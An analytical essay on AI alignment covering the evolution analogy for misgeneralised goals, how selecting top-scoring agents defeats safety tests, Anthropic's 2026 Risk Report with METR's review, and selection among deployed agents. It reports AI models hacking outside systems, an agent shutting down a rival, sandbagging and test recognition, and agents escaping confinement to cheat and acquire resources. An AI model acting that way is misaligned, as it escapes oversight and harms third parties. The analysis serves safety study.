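Breaking into a computer to do better on a test is a new way to reach a familiar end, which looks more like pursuing a goal than repeating a habit. But an incident is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because it doesn't isolate the cause. After Claude models hacked outsiders, Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained the incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back, according to Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

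Some opinions of models' ordinary behaviour are much more favourable. Before these incidents, Hubinger (2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considered most language models of the time pretty well aligned, but remained very worried about future ones.

### The argument from human evolution

Humans are the best-known example of agents whose goals differ from what the search that produced them selected for. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how many copies of its genes an organism leaves, mainly through descendants. Yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. They want food, love and status, and many use contraception.

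Langosco and colleagues give a reason to expect such substitutes. A meal provides feedback within minutes, while the number of someone's grandchildren is unknown for decades, so an agent that has to learn during its lifetime can learn much more from pursuing food. Hubinger and colleagues described the general worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training may produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and this goal may differ from the one the developers trained for.

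In a 2022 essay quoted at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), Nate Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI's skills to carry over to new fields while its good behaviour does not, which he calls the sharp left turn. He compares this to human evolution. Our ancestors' urges led them to reproduce well enough in the conditions where those urges evolved. People then learned to reason about almost anything, and they reached the Moon although selection had never favoured skill at rocket engineering, but they didn't start to eat or have sex for the sake of their genes.

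Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation, which Byrnes also quotes, is that the world corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals. An engineer with a wrong idea about bridges will see the bridge fall, whereas an agent that has the wrong goal but behaves well throughout training gets no such correction.

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), a statement they co-wrote, concludes that AI far more capable than humans would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building it with current methods is human extinction.

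### Objections to the comparison

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, objects to the analogy because evolution had to design the human learning algorithm, whereas AI developers write theirs. He prefers to compare the genome to program code, a person's lifetime to a training run, an adult to the trained agent, and evolution to the engineers. Genes specify a learner but hold little or none of its knowledge, because the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Byrnes later added that the number of connections overstates how much a brain stores, but he thinks the conclusion holds.

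Byrnes also doubts that a search could design a humanlike learner from scratch. Each candidate would have to develop a common-sense understanding of the world before anyone could score it, which might take weeks, months or more than a year. At one month per trial, a search that tested one candidate at a time would get through only 120 in ten years. When he wrote this, Byrnes knew of no leading learning algorithm that a search had discovered. The RL rule that Oh and colleagues discovered is a later exception, but their search worked within a framework that people had designed, and its agents learned games, which are much quicker to learn than the world.

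Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities grew suddenly because culture let people pass on some of the learning that, in most animals, is lost at death. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than the genes. AI training has no comparable loss to eliminate, because developers already use most of their computation to train one large model directly.

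Pope also argues that the difference between ancient and modern people is not an example of an agent behaving well in training and badly in use. Modern people acquired their tastes in surroundings that already had ice cream, rather than growing up on the savannah and encountering it later, so they are like a second agent trained on different data. The way one person's values form during a lifetime would be a closer comparison, although Pope doesn't consider even that very informative.

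Developers also have more control than evolution does. They choose the training data and can correct individual actions, whereas evolution can't intervene when an animal learns something that harms its fitness. Pope expects that training a model to take an action in one situation will make similar actions more likely in similar situations. He also expects most alignment techniques to keep working as models improve.

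*The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution isn't a person and has no goals for anyone to betray. This is true but does little to weaken the argument, which requires only a selection criterion. The essay acknowledges that one can restate the argument with evolution as a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

### Replies, and where each argument applies

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but in his 2025 essay he argues that much of the worry doesn't depend on that comparison. He imagines a designer called Ev, who wrote the human learning algorithm and chose people's innate drives 100,000 years ago. She gave them a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, and tested them in Africa, where they behaved much as she wanted. When she returns today, she finds soft drinks, video games, weight-loss drugs and birth control. Ev designed the learner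 herself, so Byrnes's earlier objection doesn't apply to her. People still surprise her because they have invented options that did not exist during her tests.

Byrnes also thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete, because progress requires people to recognise good ideas and build on them, as well as pass them on. An AI that can do all of this will keep putting itself in situations that its training didn't cover. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that no publicly available model had these abilities to any significant degree. That assessment soon became outdated, at least in mathematics, which Christiano describes as automated.

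Some writers, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, deny that the human case is a failure, because people still have children and the species has not died out. Byrnes replies that Ev's verdict would depend on exactly what she had wanted, but that she would be surprised either way. He considers supervision a more important difference, because Ev stayed away for 100,000 years while developers can watch their agents and step in. But he doubts that people will be able to follow every step of what future AI systems work out.

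Which of these arguments applies depends on how an agent learns. The human-evolution argument fits best when selection acts on whole lifetimes and each agent learns from a reward that it inherited. Ackley and Littman's grid world worked this way. Selection there stopped correcting bad evaluation networks, and this shielding effect is a small example of the problem.

To repeat the human case, Pope says, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out what the developer wants, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Ordinary RL and fine-tuning with ES don't do this, since both keep what the agent has learned from one update to the next. CoinRun is a better guide than the human case to both methods, and to evolved agents with fixed weights, because agents trained in any of these ways can acquire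 a substitute for the intended goal that earns the same score.

The story of Ev applies to agents that work for long periods, learn or keep notes, and create new options for themselves. For these agents, the training method matters less than how much they can change before anyone checks them again.

### What each training route lets a developer control

| Route | What the developer chooses | What people can inspect | What remains uncertain |
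|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The expert, the situations and which recordings to leave out | Every example, and the agent's action next to the expert's | Behaviour in situations that the expert never showed |
| Rewards and step-by-step checks | The reward, the training situations and the marks for individual steps | Actions, rewards, value predictions and any written reasoning | Which of several goals the agent has learned |
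| Fitness, environment and choice of survivors | The score, the test situations, the mutations and which agents reproduce | The family tree, stored ancestors, and small networks or programs | Which part of an agent's behaviour earned its survival |

Demonstrations give the most direct control over individual actions. A developer who wants an agent to collect coins can train it on recordings of coins being collected. But if the coin always lies at the end, the recordings, like the reward, leave it unclear whether the goal is to get the coin or reach the end. With RL, a developer can check each step and reduce the reward as soon as the agent takes a forbidden shortcut. These checks have to focus on the agent's actions, because Google's test run showed that training pressure on written reasoning can hide shortcuts.

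A fitness score can also include a penalty for forbidden actions, but selection then applies to the whole agent. Changing the environment is often a stronger control. If the coin is misplaced in half of the test levels, agents that always run to the end will lose many points, and the developer doesn't have to specify how an agent should find the coin.

If a genetic algorithm stores each network as a list of random seeds, a program can rebuild every ancestor exactly. Suppose an agent with 500 mutations ignores coins, its earliest ancestor collected them, and the behaviour changed only once. Testing the middle ancestor shows which half of the lineage contains the change, and repeating this finds the mutation in at most nine tests, because 2⁹ is more than 500. An RL developer can do the same with saved versions of an agent, but these are usually further apart in training. In both cases, the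 search shows when the behaviour changed but not how, because one mutation may alter millions of weights slightly.

Inspecting a small evolved network can tell us more about its behaviour. NEAT's maze controllers had about 33 connections, few enough to draw on a page. If no path leads from a sensor to the outputs, the network cannot respond to that sensor in any situation, which is a stronger conclusion than any number of tests could support. In the experiment with food and poison, missing connections suggested that the networks had not learned to tell the two apart. Short evolved programs may also be readable. Inspection doesn't help much with a language model fine-tuned with ES, because the model still has billions of weights.

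### How selection weakens a safety test

Choosing the best of many agents can undo most of the protection that a safety test provides. Suppose a run produces 1,000 agents, of which ten are unsafe, and all ten score higher than the safe ones, perhaps because they take shortcuts. The test passes every safe agent and misses each unsafe one with an independent probability of 0.1. The developer discards the agents that fail and picks the highest scorer from the rest. This agent will be unsafe if the test misses at least one of the ten, which has a probability of about 0.65.

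On average, one unsafe agent passes along with the 990 safe ones. If the developer picked at random, the chosen agent would be unsafe only about 0.1% of the time. But the highest scorer is unsafe whenever at least one unsafe agent gets through, which has a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The chosen agent is therefore unsafe about 65% of the time, even though the test catches 90% of unsafe agents.

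A second test with the same miss rate reduces this risk to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. A second test that misses the same agents doesn't help. With a single test, the miss rate would have to fall to about 0.5% to bring the risk down to 5%. The risk also grows with the population. If 100 of 10,000 agents are unsafe, at least one is almost certain to pass a single test with the original miss rate.

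The assumption that every unsafe agent outscores every safe one is extreme, but reward hacking gives some reason to expect unsafe agents near the top. A developer can reduce the danger by accepting a slightly lower score. Suppose 100 agents are good enough for the job, including all ten unsafe ones. If the developer tests these 100 and picks at random from those that pass, the chance of picking an unsafe agent is only about 1%.

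The same calculation applies to an engineer who picks the best of many RL runs or saved models. Evolution adds a problem if the test also determines which agents reproduce, because selection then favours anything that helps an agent pass. Ofria's digital organisms evolved in this way to behave differently in the test.

### How far developers can rule out misalignment

Nobody knows the miss rate of a safety test on real language models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It supports this with four weaker claims. Experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests each make such misalignment unlikely. Experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of the models' actual training each make it somewhat unlikely.

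Four claims like these can justify a stronger one if their errors are mostly independent. If four checks each miss a problem 20% of the time, they will all miss it only 0.16% of the time if they are independent, but 20% of the time if they share the same blind spot. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe, which could be one such blind spot. Kumari reports that such models could also underperform on purpose to hide what they can do. Anthropic also acknowledges that misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

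In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. In one controlled experiment, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and the Mythos 5 model shut down a rival agent.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think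 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not redact anything, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

A risk that is low because models have limited capabilities may not stay low as they improve. The review also suggests that even a developer with access to the weights and the full training history cannot yet show that a large model has the intended goals. For now, it is easier to verify what an agent can do than what its goals are. For example, an engineer can confirm that a warehouse robot has no network connection without knowing what goals it has learned.

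### Selection outside the developer's control

Deployed agents can undergo selection even when developers aren't choosing among them. Selection needs only copies that vary, pass on their differences and leave different numbers of further copies. Suppose one deployed agent in 1,000 has a trait, and the ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it grows by 5% each week. After about 142 weeks, half of all the agents will have the trait, even if nobody wanted it or knew about it. The trait might be usefulness, or it might be a tendency for an agent to make itself hard to replace.

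Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to *The Selfish Machine*, an essay responding to the paper, Hendrycks thinks competition between companies and between militaries already puts AI systems under natural selection. He expects this to make them selfish and eager for dominance, like other evolved creatures.

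*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper with the same title as the essay, examines how far this reasoning holds. It notes that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. But the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders, for example, have often favoured docile animals. Companies that choose models partly for obedience put similar pressure on AI systems, although a customer may choose a model that only seems obedient. Selection also doesn't always produce selfishness. Axelrod and Forrest's Prisoner's Dilemma players evolved tit for tat first, and only later a way to exploit some opponents.

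Hendrycks's argument is strongest for agents that copy themselves without human supervision. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. They describe successive groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, then were wiped out and started again. All three campaign against building superintelligence and use dramatic language in their account, but Christiano also treats the takeover of the evaluation cluster as a serious warning, while noting that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for a full takeover.

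Agents that gather resources become an evolving population only if their copies differ, pass on those differences and last long enough for the faster-spreading ones to take over. Even if all the copies run on the same frozen weights, they can differ in their notes, instructions and tools, which they could pass on to new copies.

Developers can interrupt this process by securing the weights, confining agents to isolated environments, erasing notes between runs, and logging which agent started which. Anthropic lists the first two among its safeguards, though the 2026 incidents show that confinement can fail. Even partial measures slow the spread of a trait. Cutting its weekly advantage from 5% to 1% increases the time it takes to reach half of the population from 142 weeks to about 694, which gives people over ten more years to notice it.
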